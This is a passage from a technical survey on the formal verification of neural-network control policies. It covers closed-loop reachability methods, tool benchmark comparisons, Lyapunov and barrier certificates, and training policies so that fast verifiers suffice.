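| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

After ten steps, the computed set is 59,049 times as wide as the true one, because the calculation does not track how u depends on x. A better single-decision verifier would not help, since the range of u is already exact for the set of states at each step.

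The remedy is to write the state x and the action u as functions of the starting state a. Then x = a, u = −0.5a and the next state is x′ = 0.5a, which is exact. For a neural network, such a formula is only approximate, so the verifier has to add an error term. Each step halves the existing errors along with the state, so if the added error is at most 0.01 per step, the radius r of the computed set follows r′ = 0.5r + 0.01 and settles at about 0.02.

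In practice the error also depends on the width of the set, and grows roughly with its square when a straight line approximates a smooth curve. If the error is 0.4r², the radius after each step is r′ = 0.5r + 0.4r². From a radius of 1, the set shrinks to less than 0.02 in ten steps. From a radius of 1.5, it grows to 1.65 after one step, 6.84 after five and more than 200 after seven. The boundary between the two outcomes is a starting radius of 1.25.

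A slightly tighter method, with an error of 0.3r², raises this boundary to 1.67, so a set that starts at 1.5 now shrinks. A 25 per cent difference in the error of a single step can therefore determine whether the verifier proves the property or returns "unknown".

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope consists of a centre and fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In the example, the state and action share the only factor, a, so the −0.5a in the action cancels half of the a in the state. Adding zonotopes and multiplying them by matrices are exact and fast.

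Computation grows because each unit of the policy that the verifier cannot treat as linear needs an error term, which becomes a new generator. A policy with 128 such units would add 128 generators per step, or 6,400 over 50 steps. Tools therefore merge small generators into a box from time to time, which loses the dependence those generators recorded. Polynomial zonotopes, which the reachability tool CORA uses, also allow products of factors such as a², so they can describe curved sets, but they take more computation.

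Star sets keep the starting coordinates too, but the number of exact stars can grow at every unstable unit. The network verifier NNV passes approximate stars through the policy and uses CORA's zonotopes for a nonlinear environment. Its documented procedure encloses the result in a box after each step, which keeps the number of sets small but discards the links between the state variables.

### Taylor models

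A Taylor model uses a polynomial to track how a state depends on the starting state. It adds an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error, so the result is sound.

Suppose x = a + [−0.1, 0.1], with a between −1 and 1. Squaring gives a² plus a remainder. The cross terms contribute ±0.1 twice and the square of the old remainder ±0.01, so

x² = a² + [−0.21, 0.21].

If the tool allows only polynomials of degree 1, it must also move a² into the remainder. The result is the interval [−0.21, 1.21], which no longer depends on a. Higher degrees preserve more of the dependence but need more terms. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 10 terms for two state variables and up to 455 for twelve.

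POLAR passes Taylor models through the policy layer by layer. It can use the ordinary Taylor polynomial for smooth units such as tanh, but ReLU has no Taylor polynomial at its bend, so POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials there. These are weighted averages of the function's values at equally spaced points. For ReLU between −2 and 2, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 is h/2 + 1, the top edge of the triangle from earlier, which is too high by 1 at the bend. The polynomial of degree 2, (h + 2)²/8, is too high by 0.5 there, and the one of degree 4 by 0.375.

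Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *POLAR-Express* that the largest error always occurs at the bend, so their tool can compute the error from a single value. The general method estimates it from many sample points and adds a safety margin. On one ReLU benchmark, POLAR-Express produced tighter sets than POLAR and took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for POLAR.

### Symbolic remainders

The remainders are still intervals, and intervals grow unnecessarily when a matrix rotates them, which is called the wrapping effect. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an upright square makes the sides 1.41 times as long. After eight rounds of rotating and enclosing, the original square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide.

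POLAR avoids much of this growth by storing each remainder with the matrices that act on it, multiplying the matrices first, and computing an interval only at the end. In the example, the product of the eight rotations is the identity, so the square keeps its size. This method makes computation grow quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly, but the extra computation is small for a policy with two or three hidden layers.

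### Splitting the starting set

Every method becomes tighter if the verifier splits the starting set into smaller parts and follows each one separately, but splitting is a poor substitute for tracking how the variables depend on each other. In the simple loop, a verifier that treats u as independent of x would need about 580 parts to keep the computed set within ±0.1 after ten steps, and about 33,000 after twenty. The number rises quickly with more state variables, since halving each of twelve variables once gives 4,096 parts.

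Splitting the starting set can be a good use of time for a method that already keeps some of the dependence. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) showed this with Reach-LP, which bounds the policy by linear functions. Reach-LP is much faster but looser than the older Reach-SDP, which solves an optimisation problem over matrices. Spending some of the saved time on splitting made Reach-LP's result tighter than Reach-SDP's.

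### The POLAR-Express comparison of 2023

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives on twelve control systems. Six are small problems with two to four network inputs, and each was tested with four different networks. The other six are a car climbing a hill, adaptive cruise control, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, attitude control, and two quadrotors. Most tasks involve checking whether the system always reaches a target region within a fixed number of steps. In the docking task, the spacecraft must instead stay below a speed limit for 120 control steps, and the limit falls as the spacecraft approaches its goal.

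All tools ran on a computer with a six-core 2.2 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory, plus a small graphics card for α,β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues tuned each tool for each benchmark. They tried to get sets of similar size from all the tools, then compared only the times. If a tool could not settle a task, they reported the best result they had found.

The table covers 29 tasks from eleven of the systems. A task counts as settled if the tool proved or disproved the property. Verisig 2.0 and RINO cannot handle ReLU, so they attempted fewer tasks.

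| Tool | Tasks settled | Cruise control | Docking | Attitude control | Quadrotor, 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 of 29 | proved, 2.8 s | proved, 45.5 s | proved, 8.6 s | proved, 529 s |
| CORA | 25 of 28 | proved, 3.7 s | proved, 33.5 s | proved, 1.9 s | invalid set |
| JuliaReach | 18 of 28 | unknown, 30 s | proved, 37.3 s | proved, 19.9 s | unknown, 61 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | 13 of 17 | proved, 1,980 s | unknown, 3,331 s | unknown, 1,272 s | unknown, 17,940 s |
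| RINO | 12 of 17 | proved, 10.1 s | crash | proved, 121 s | crash |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 2 of 29 | unknown, 1,806 s | unknown, 3,120 s | unknown, 583 s | unknown, 370 s |
| NNV | 0 of 29 | unknown, 40 s | unknown, 74 s | unknown, 358 s | unknown, 326 s |

(CORA's count includes three results on a benchmark where both its sets and its simulations deviated from those of the other tools.)

Only three tools could handle the remaining task, in which a quadrotor has to stay close to a moving reference point for 30 control steps. POLAR-Express proved the quadrotor safe in 13.1 seconds and Verisig 2.0 did so in 961.4 seconds. After 10,854 seconds, about three hours, the combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* still had not determined whether it was safe.

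The bottom two rows show that the single-decision results carry over poorly to closed loops. α,β-CROWN, the repeated winner of VNN-COMP, settled only two of 29 tasks when paired with Flow*, a Taylor-model tool for differential equations. In this pairing, α,β-CROWN computes a range of actions and Flow* computes where those actions can lead. Each handover loses the link between state and action, as in the simple loop. Wang and colleagues included the pair as a baseline for this approach, so its result is weak evidence of what α,β-CROWN could do in a better design.

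Wang and colleagues built the winning tool and also chose the settings for its rivals, which clearly weakens the comparison. The developers of the other tools might have found better settings. Two of the systems, attitude control and the 12-state quadrotor, also come from Wang and colleagues' own earlier work on POLAR.

POLAR-Express was also slower than CORA on docking and on attitude control, where CORA was more than four times as fast. JuliaReach took between 16.6 and 20.4 seconds on every small problem, however different, which suggests a large fixed overhead. JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up, but Wang and colleagues counted the first. If about 16 seconds of each run were overhead, JuliaReach would have needed roughly 21 seconds for docking and 4 for attitude control, less than POLAR-Express in both cases. The comparison still establishes that tools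 which track dependence through the whole loop can settle tasks that separate range calculations cannot.

### When tightness saves time

Wang and colleagues attribute the long runtimes of α,β-CROWN with Flow* to loose sets. They argue that α,β-CROWN itself is fast, but that a large over-approximation slows the computation of all later steps.

Wide sets can slow a Taylor-model tool in two ways. To follow a differential equation over a short interval, the tool guesses a remainder and checks whether the equation maps the guess into itself. If not, it enlarges the guess and tries again, and wide sets can take more attempts. The quadrotor's controller also switches between a fixed set of commands. A wide set is more likely to contain states with different commands, and the tool has to follow each of them.

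However, the published times do not isolate this effect. The combination took 3 seconds per control step on the hill-climbing task (450 seconds for 150 steps) and 6.6 seconds per step on a small ReLU network. α,β-CROWN took 6.7 seconds just to start in the 2022 competition, so fixed overhead could explain part of the delay. NNV's sets were also loose, yet most of its completed runs ended within 30 seconds.

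Better evidence comes from comparisons within one program. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) studies policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Its program computes an upper limit on the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

The method starts with a region of states and uses mixed-integer programming to bound each action's score in that region. It uses these bounds to derive a range for each action's probability. If the range is wider than a chosen threshold, it splits the region. Otherwise, it computes the regions each action can lead to and repeats the process from those regions. The result is a finite model with intervals in place of exact probabilities, and a standard algorithm finds the worst case. The method thus combines an exact solver for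 single decisions with an over-approximation of the closed loop.

In the cruise-control task, the policy has two hidden layers of 64 units, and the car it controls must not hit the car in front within seven steps. The table gives the upper limit on the probability of a collision and the running time on a four-core computer. The regions were rectangles, octagons, or polyhedra with faces chosen to suit the policy. "Merging" means the program absorbs a new region into an older one that contains it.

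| Threshold | Merging | Rectangles | Octagons | Chosen polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0.62, 29 min | 0.12, 30 min | 0.53, 34 min |
| 0.5 | no | 0.17, 64 min | 0.12, 52 min | 0.16, 48 min |
| 0.33 | yes | 0.084, 85 min | 0.078, 60 min | 0.47, 70 min |
| 0.33 | no | 0.040, 176 min | 0.031, 152 min | 0.038, 113 min |

Octagons gave a lower limit than rectangles in every row and were faster in three of the four. They describe each region more closely, so the program generates fewer regions that only the approximation can reach. With the coarse threshold and merging, the limit fell from 0.62 to 0.12 for one extra minute.

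The other two settings show the usual trade-off. For octagons, the strictest setting took five times as long as the loosest and reduced the limit to about a quarter of its value. Merging saves time but can greatly reduce precision. With rectangles and the coarse threshold, merging more than halved the running time but raised the limit from 0.17 to 0.62. With octagons at the same threshold, it saved 22 minutes and left the reported limit unchanged.

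More flexible shapes did not always help. The chosen polyhedra did badly whenever the program merged regions. Bacci and Parker suspect that these polyhedra group large areas of the state space, which then overlap with the unsafe region. All of these figures are upper limits, so even 0.62 is compatible with a policy that never crashes.

### A grid in place of moving sets

Verification can also avoid compounding errors by not passing sets from step to step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead covers the state space with a grid and computes, backwards in time, how close the system can come to failure from each grid point. The points from which the system can fail form the unsafe starting set.

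RoVer-CoRe's developers compared it with NNV 2.0 on a simulated rover that must avoid one obstacle despite errors in its estimated position and direction. Both tools analysed the same ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The volumes are in square metres times radians, and smaller volumes are tighter.

| Time horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
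| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

The ratio grows because NNV's sets accumulate error at every step, mainly from the boxes around them. RoVer-CoRe needs only a range of possible actions at each grid point, which it computes with α,β-CROWN. Each range covers the position error around one point instead of the whole reachable set, so α,β-CROWN works well here even though it did badly with Flow*.

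RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics card, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. These times are hard to compare because the hardware differs, and Lin and colleagues developed RoVer-CoRe, the faster tool. A more important limit on RoVer-CoRe is the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million points, but a full quadrotor model with twelve would need 10²⁴. Moving sets remain the practical choice for systems of that size.

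### ARCH-COMP and better polynomials

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for dynamical systems, is the closed-loop counterpart to VNN-COMP and has a category for neural-network controllers. One of its benchmarks is TORA, in which a rotating weight has to stabilise a cart on a spring. Xie and Alanwar (2026) used it in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* to test whether the choice of polynomial affects the verdict.

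Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the point they are expanded around, and for some functions they fail beyond a fixed distance from it. This distance is π when the expansion is around the centre of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. If the curve is four times as steep, the distance is about 0.8. Past this distance, adding more terms makes the approximation worse. Chebyshev polynomials fit the whole interval and have no such limit, although wide intervals need a higher degree.

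Xie and Alanwar ran both kinds in the same program, representing sets as polynomial zonotopes. On three published ARCH-COMP problems (TORA with two networks, and cruise control), both proved the property, and their sets agreed to eight digits. With the published starting sets, these problems are too easy to show any difference between the two.

The Taylor and Chebyshev methods gave clearly different results once the starting set was much larger. With TORA's starting set enlarged 82 times, the widths of the two computed sets differed by at most a factor of 1.1 for the first five steps. The Taylor set was 1.7 times as wide as the Chebyshev set at step 7 and 3.6 times as wide at step 9, and at step 10 it passed the limit at which the program stops. The Chebyshev method completed the run, and its set stayed within eight times the width of the true one. In two other systems, the Taylor method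 failed to prove the property at steps 17 and 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev method proved it for all 100. The simple loop behaves the same way near its boundary, where a small difference in error determines whether the set shrinks or explodes.

The gain is smaller than these examples suggest. In most of the smooth systems, Chebyshev polynomials allowed a starting set only 7 to 22 per cent wider than Taylor polynomials did, but for the two TORA networks it was 34 and 67 per cent wider. There was no gain on a ReLU controller. The advantage was larger in an earlier version of the experiment and shrank when Xie and Alanwar improved the Taylor version's error bounds. Their proofs cover only a model that moves in discrete steps, and extending them to the motion between steps would need further error terms.

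Splitting the starting set can make up for the Taylor version's weaker polynomials. On one system, near the limit of the Chebyshev version, the Taylor version had to split the set into two parts and took twice the time to prove the same property. A user who needs only one proof may find this easier than changing tools.

### Parallel reachability on graphics processors

The newest tools gain most of their speed from hardware. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, which combines simple Taylor models with CROWN bounds on a graphics processor. Its polynomials are linear, with at most one limited kind of quadratic term. This restriction loses some precision, but it makes every calculation a fixed-size matrix operation that the processor can run for many starting sets at once.

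DiffReach also keeps the link between state and action when it moves from the environment to the policy. Shen and Chou write that earlier tools of this type, including POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically convert their Taylor models to intervals at this point. That seems wrong for POLAR, which passes Taylor models through every layer.

The DiffReach experiments compared it with one tighter and one looser method on 128 random starting sets over ten steps. The tighter method applied CROWN to all the steps jointly, as if they formed a single deep network. DiffReach loses a little of the dependence that this method keeps, and its sets were slightly larger, but it was about 100 times as fast. The looser method, immrax, passes intervals through a quadrotor model and loses most of the dependence. It was only slightly faster than DiffReach, and in some settings up to 95 per cent of its sets grew until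 the numbers overflowed.

Parallel hardware also makes splitting cheaper. In one test, dividing the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume of the reachable set by 70 per cent, while the running time only rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On a robot arm with 40 state variables, splitting helped less. The computed range of the arm's tip was 75 per cent wider in one direction than the range found by sampling, and 512 parts reduced the excess to 53 per cent. That many parts are enough to halve only nine of the 40 variables. (Sampling misses some reachable states, so the true excess is smaller.)

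System size alone is no longer the main obstacle. DiffReach computed 100 steps for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The position ranges it computed were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling.

Tight bounds remain difficult to compute over long runs. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a quadrotor with a learned controller to five times its original length, 42 per cent of the computed sets became infinite. The median volume of the rest was 18.6 times that of the sampled sets. Splitting along the three angles that describe the quadrotor's orientation reduced the share of infinite sets to 24 per cent and the median volume ratio to 6.2.

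## Does proving safety for unlimited time need an exact verifier?

Proving safety for unlimited time does not need an exact verifier. Such a proof relies on a single-step condition that holds at every state in a region, and sound bounds can prove this condition if the verifier splits the region finely enough. Exact verifiers exist only for special cases. Tightness still matters, mainly near the state where the system should settle and at the edge of the region.

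### One step in place of all future time

Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the policy acts, so that g includes both the policy and the environment. A set S is invariant if

g(x) ∈ S for every x in S.

A system that starts in S stays there forever, because the condition applies again after each step. If S contains no unsafe states, the policy is safe for unlimited time from every state in S.

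In the loop from the previous section, x′ = x + u and u = −0.5x. Let S be the range from −1 to 1. A verifier that treats u as independent of x computes a range of ±1.5 for the next state, so it can't prove that S is invariant. If it splits S at zero, the upper half gives u between −0.5 and 0 and x′ between −0.5 and 1, which lies inside S. The lower half works the same way, so two boxes are enough to prove that x stays within ±1 forever. The same verifier needed about 580 parts to keep the computed set within ±0.1 for ten steps. The goals differ, but errors don't build up in the invariance proof because it never uses a computed set as the start of the next calculation.

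A Lyapunov function can also prove that the system settles. It assigns each state a number V(x), much like an energy, which is zero at a target state x* (the equilibrium) and positive everywhere else. The condition on an invariant set S is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. V then shrinks at every step, and the system converges to x*. With κ = 0.1, V falls to at most 35 per cent of its starting value after ten steps and 0.5 per cent after fifty. The verifier need not check that V is positive if the formula for V guarantees it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a quadratic formula of this kind for some systems and a neural network with an added positive term for others.

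A barrier function proves safety without convergence. Its value h(x) is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, let f(x, u) be the rate at which the state changes under action u, and let π be the policy. The condition is then

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall while it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge, where h = 0, so the system cannot cross. A pole that swings forever within its limits can satisfy this condition.

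Li and colleagues also describe a weaker version, the control barrier function, which replaces π(x) with the best action available. It proves that a safe action exists in every state, but not that the policy chooses it, so the running system needs a filter that overrides the policy's unsafe actions.

Someone has to find S, V or h first, and V or h is often itself a neural network. Marzari and colleagues write that such certificates shift the verification burden without eliminating it. Completeness is also less useful here than in a single-decision check, because a state where V rises proves only that this V is unsuitable. The policy may still be stable, and a different V might prove it.

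### Close to the equilibrium

The Lyapunov condition has no margin at the equilibrium, because V(x*) and V(g(x*)) are both zero. In the simple loop, with V = |x| and κ = 0.1, the condition is |x′| ≤ 0.9|x|, which holds because |x′| = 0.5|x|. But on a piece from a to b, with a > 0, the verifier that treats u as independent can only bound |x′| by b − 0.5a. This bound must be no larger than 0.9a, the smallest value of 0.9|x| on the piece, so the verifier succeeds only if b ≤ 1.4a.

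The pieces must therefore shrink as they approach zero. The verifier needs 14 pieces to get from 1 to 0.01 and 28 to reach 0.0001, and it never reaches zero.

A verifier that keeps the link between x and u needs only two pieces, one on each side of zero. For x between 0 and 1, |x′| − 0.9|x| equals −0.4x, which is never positive, and the negative side is symmetric. This works only if the cut falls exactly at zero, because a linear bound across the bend in |x| leaves an error. If the box runs from −1 to 2 and the verifier always cuts boxes in half, no cut lands on zero and the proof never finishes. Yang and colleagues therefore changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium.

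Another remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood around x*. For continuous time, Li and colleagues give a condition that requires V to fall only where it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. Together with a check that the system cannot leave through the sides of the box, this proves that every run starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, but not that it settles at x*.

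A small tolerance also helps, but it can undermine a proof for unlimited time. One code example in Li and colleagues' tutorial sets κ = 0.1 and accepts the condition if V(g(x)) exceeds 0.9V(x) by less than 10⁻⁶. V then settles at no more than 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, which is usually harmless. But the tutorial's simplified formula omits κ, and with the same tolerance it would let V rise by almost 10⁻⁶ at every step, or nearly 1 over a million steps.

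The same arithmetic applies to disturbances such as gusts of wind. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the system stays in the region where V is at most ρ, provided that ν/κ ≤ ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, ρ must be at least 0.5.

### At the edge of the region

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN take boxes as input, but the region where V is below some level ρ usually has a curved edge. Earlier methods demanded that V fall throughout a box B, then used the largest level set that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues instead check, for every x in B, that

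V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

The proven region is the part of B where V is below ρ. States outside this region satisfy the first alternative, so the policy need not be stable there. g(x) must be in B because a system that moves in discrete steps could otherwise jump out of the box. In Yang and colleagues' two-dimensional example, where each step multiplies the state by 0.9, the proven region is the whole square, with an area of 4. The older method finds only the circle inside the square, with an area of 3.14.

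For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a proof was possible under the new condition but not the old one. A gradient search always found counterexamples to the old condition during training, so the condition was false and even an exact verifier could not have proved it.

The new condition is hardest to check at the edge of the region. A small box that straddles the edge contains states with V below ρ, so the verifier has to prove that V falls throughout the box, including the part outside the region. Suppose V = |x| and the decrease condition holds up to |x| = 1 but fails beyond it. With ρ = 0.9, a box can extend 0.1 past the edge, but with ρ = 0.99, only 0.01. Users want the largest region, and Yang and colleagues search for it by raising ρ until verification fails, so the search ends where the check is hardest.

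### Mixed-integer programming, dReal and bound propagation

Mixed-integer programming can describe a ReLU policy exactly, but it needs a piecewise-linear environment. A pendulum's equations contain a sine, which the user first has to approximate or enclose with piecewise-linear functions, so the answer is exact only for the altered model.

Yang and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with the mixed-integer verifier of DITL, a method Wu and colleagues published in 2023. Both verifiers checked the same networks, which came from DITL.

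| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN (s) | Mixed-integer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 129 | 448 |
| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | 217 | 1,935 |

α,β-CROWN spent most of its time on the pendulum starting up. On the two larger systems, it was 3.5 and 9 times as fast as the mixed-integer verifier. The speedup can't be credited to the solver alone, because α,β-CROWN checked the new condition while the mixed-integer verifier checked the old one. Yang and colleagues also extended α,β-CROWN for this work, so they had a stake in the result.

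The last row is also affected by a mistake in DITL's code. The code was meant to leave out only states in which all six variables were within 0.1 of zero, but it left out every state in which at least one was. The check therefore proved nothing for about 47 per cent of the box. Yang and colleagues used the same reduced region to keep the times comparable. With the mistake corrected, DITL's training no longer succeeded on this system.

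dReal is a satisfiability solver for formulas over the real numbers, including sines and exponentials. It searches for a counterexample and allows a tolerance δ. If it finds that none exists, the property holds exactly. Otherwise, it reports only that a counterexample exists once the formula is loosened by up to δ, which may be a false alarm. dReal is thus sound but not complete. In the simple loop, the margin is 0.4|x|, so with δ = 0.001 false alarms are possible wherever |x| is below 0.0025. Users have to exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

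There is little evidence on dReal's speed. Li and colleagues claim that α,β-CROWN scales much better, but they give no timings. Yang and colleagues compare their method with a 2019 method that relies on satisfiability solving, but only by the regions each produced. Their pendulum region is larger and contains the older one. However, the older method searched only a disc of radius 6, with an area of 113, while theirs searched a square with an area of 576 and proved 239 of it, so the older method could not have matched that with any solver. Yang and colleagues also report that the older method had difficulty with more than two state variables, which fits the claim about scaling.

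### Times and regions for the pendulum and the quadrotor

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained new policies for the same systems and verified them with α,β-CROWN too. The training produces a list of small boxes that the verifier can use as a starting point. In the table, the 2024 baseline is Yang and colleagues' policies, and the successors are Shi and colleagues'. "Region" is the volume of the proven region, in units that differ between rows.

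| System | Baseline: time | Baseline: region | Successor: time from scratch | Successor: time from saved boxes | Successor: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 94 s | 6.26 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

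In the second and fourth rows, the policy doesn't see the full state. A second network estimates it from sensor readings, and the verifier must also cover the estimation errors, which doubles the number of variables. These proofs allow for a wrong initial estimate but not for sensor noise during the run.

The gains in the table come from different policies and saved boxes, not from a change of verifier type. Shi and colleagues also list a Cartpole region of 0.037 for DITL's network, verified in 2.2 minutes, and a region of 1.35 for their own network, verified in 2.7 seconds. The 2.2 minutes match α,β-CROWN's 129 seconds in the earlier table, so that time does not come from a mixed-integer verifier either.

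The lidar quadrotor's region grew 164-fold in volume, but because it has eight dimensions, it became only about 1.9 times as wide in each. For the first pendulum, the successor's region fills about 88 per cent of the box that the verifier searched. It fills about 1 per cent for the quadrotor and about 0.1 per cent for the quadrotor with lidar. A drone that starts elsewhere in the box may still be stable, but the proof does not cover it.

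The difficulty comes from the number of state variables more than from the size of the policy. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor policies have only two layers of eight units, and Shi and colleagues use the same designs. Starting from the saved boxes, α,β-CROWN still processed 12 more boxes for the first pendulum, 154 million for the quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar. It processed about three million boxes per second on the quadrotor. Fast, loose bounds can therefore prove stability for unlimited time, but the number of boxes limits the method to systems with few variables, and neither study has a system with more than eight.

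### Searching for an invariant set with template polyhedra

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) proves safety for unlimited time without a Lyapunov or barrier function. Its program encloses the states that the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on. It stops when the newest set lies inside the earlier ones, because no new states can follow. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for unlimited time. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the sets are over-approximations. Errors build up in this method until the search ends, and it may never end.

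Each set is a union of template polyhedra, shapes whose faces point in directions fixed in advance. For each direction, a mixed-integer program finds how far the next states extend. The program encodes the ReLU policy exactly but encloses nonlinear parts of the environment in a grid of intervals, so the method as a whole is approximate.

The template determines both how long the analysis takes and how precise it is. With six state variables, a rectangle has 12 directions, while an octagon, which also bounds the sum and difference of each pair of variables, has 72. Each direction requires a separate optimisation for every action and every polyhedron.

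More precision can also prevent a proof. In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Rectangles don't capture how the two positions are related, so the computed set soon includes a collision. Octagons avoid this by bounding the distance between the cars, but they also bound each car's absolute position. Each new set therefore lies further down the road, never inside an earlier one, and the search never ends. Bacci and colleagues instead chose eight directions that bound the distance but not the absolute positions. The resulting sets are looser than octagons but made a proof possible.

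The Cartpole template also has eight directions, which cover only the pole's angle and angular velocity. It can be used to prove that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright, but it doesn't limit how far the cart travels. The table shows how many policies the program proved safe within 300 seconds each. The averages include only successful runs.

| Task | Template | Proved safe | Steps until the sets closed | Time (s) |
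|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 |
| Cruise control | chosen | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 |
| Cruise control, noisy sensors | chosen | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 |
| Cartpole, steps of 0.001 s | chosen | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 |
| Cartpole, steps of 0.02 s | chosen | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 |

On the bouncing ball, octagons needed fewer steps than rectangles but slightly more time. Both failed on cruise control and Cartpole, so whether the program could prove anything there depended on the template, which a person chose for each task.

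The program can prove that a policy is safe but not that it is unsafe, so Bacci and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the fourth row that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe with noisy sensors. Some of the other 17 policies may also be safe, but the proofs would need a better template or more than 300 seconds.

They also tried range analysis, which examines the policy separately from the environment. For each action, it computes the range of observations in which the policy might choose that action, then allows the action anywhere in that range. This failed for every policy, either giving an inconclusive result or running out of time. This is probably because the decision to brake depends on distance and speed together, so the separate ranges for braking and accelerating overlap widely, and the analysis allows acceleration when the car is already too close.

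## Can a policy be trained so that a fast verifier is enough?

On small control tasks, training can often make a fast verifier sufficient. The tightness of a bound depends on the policy's weights as well as the verifier, and training can favour weights that are easy to bound. Fast bounds can then prove properties that would otherwise need a slower method. The trained policy still needs a sound check, because a low training loss does not prove that the properties hold.

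### Same actions, different bounds

In the simple loop from the earlier sections, the next state is x′ = x + u and the policy chooses u = −0.5x. For x between −1 and 1, both of these small ReLU networks compute exactly that action:

- one unit: u = 0.5 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1)
- three units: u = 2.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 2.5 − 3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

The one-unit network is easy to bound because x + 1 is never negative, so its unit is always on. CROWN, which encloses each unit between straight lines, computes the next state's exact range, ±0.5. In the three-unit network, two units switch at zero, and their large weights multiply the error at each bend. Even with the best slopes, CROWN can only show that the next state lies within ±1.5. It can therefore prove that the one-unit policy shrinks the range of states but not that the three-unit policy does, although the two act identically.

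Splitting the range at zero solves the problem because no unit then switches within either half. But the number of splits can grow quickly with more units and state variables. Training that avoids weights like these can reduce the need for splitting.

Weight size matters in larger networks too. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues gave policies larger random starting weights on six control tasks. The reachability tool Verisig 2.0 then computed reachable sets with large errors on five of the tasks, and it could not finish on one of those five.

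### Adding the bounds to the training loss

The most direct approach is to compute the bounds during training and penalise loose ones. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) does this with CROWN. At each training step, the program computes a box around the reachable states for every time step. Each box is a differentiable function of the policy's weights, so the program can calculate how to change each weight to improve the box.

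The loss is a weighted sum of several terms. One measures the distance from the centre of each box to the goal, and others reward overlap with the goal and penalise overlap with obstacles. The term for tightness is the total volume of the boxes:

volume term = Σₜ Πᵢ (upper bound of variable i at time t − lower bound of variable i at time t).

There is no separate reward from the environment. The policy learns only from the computed boxes.

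A box can be smaller because the verifier's error is smaller or because the true set is smaller. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies to control the speed and turning rate of a unicycle, a simple vehicle, with a weight of 4 on the volume term for one policy and 0.05 for the other. In sampled runs, the vehicle behaved almost identically under both policies, but the CROWN boxes were much tighter for the policy trained with weight 4. Most of the gain must therefore have come from a smaller verification error.

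The evidence is two plots for one task, without a measured ratio of volumes. Chaudhury and colleagues also write that branch and bound would need much more computation to reach similar tightness for the other policy. This is plausible, but they did not measure how long it would take.

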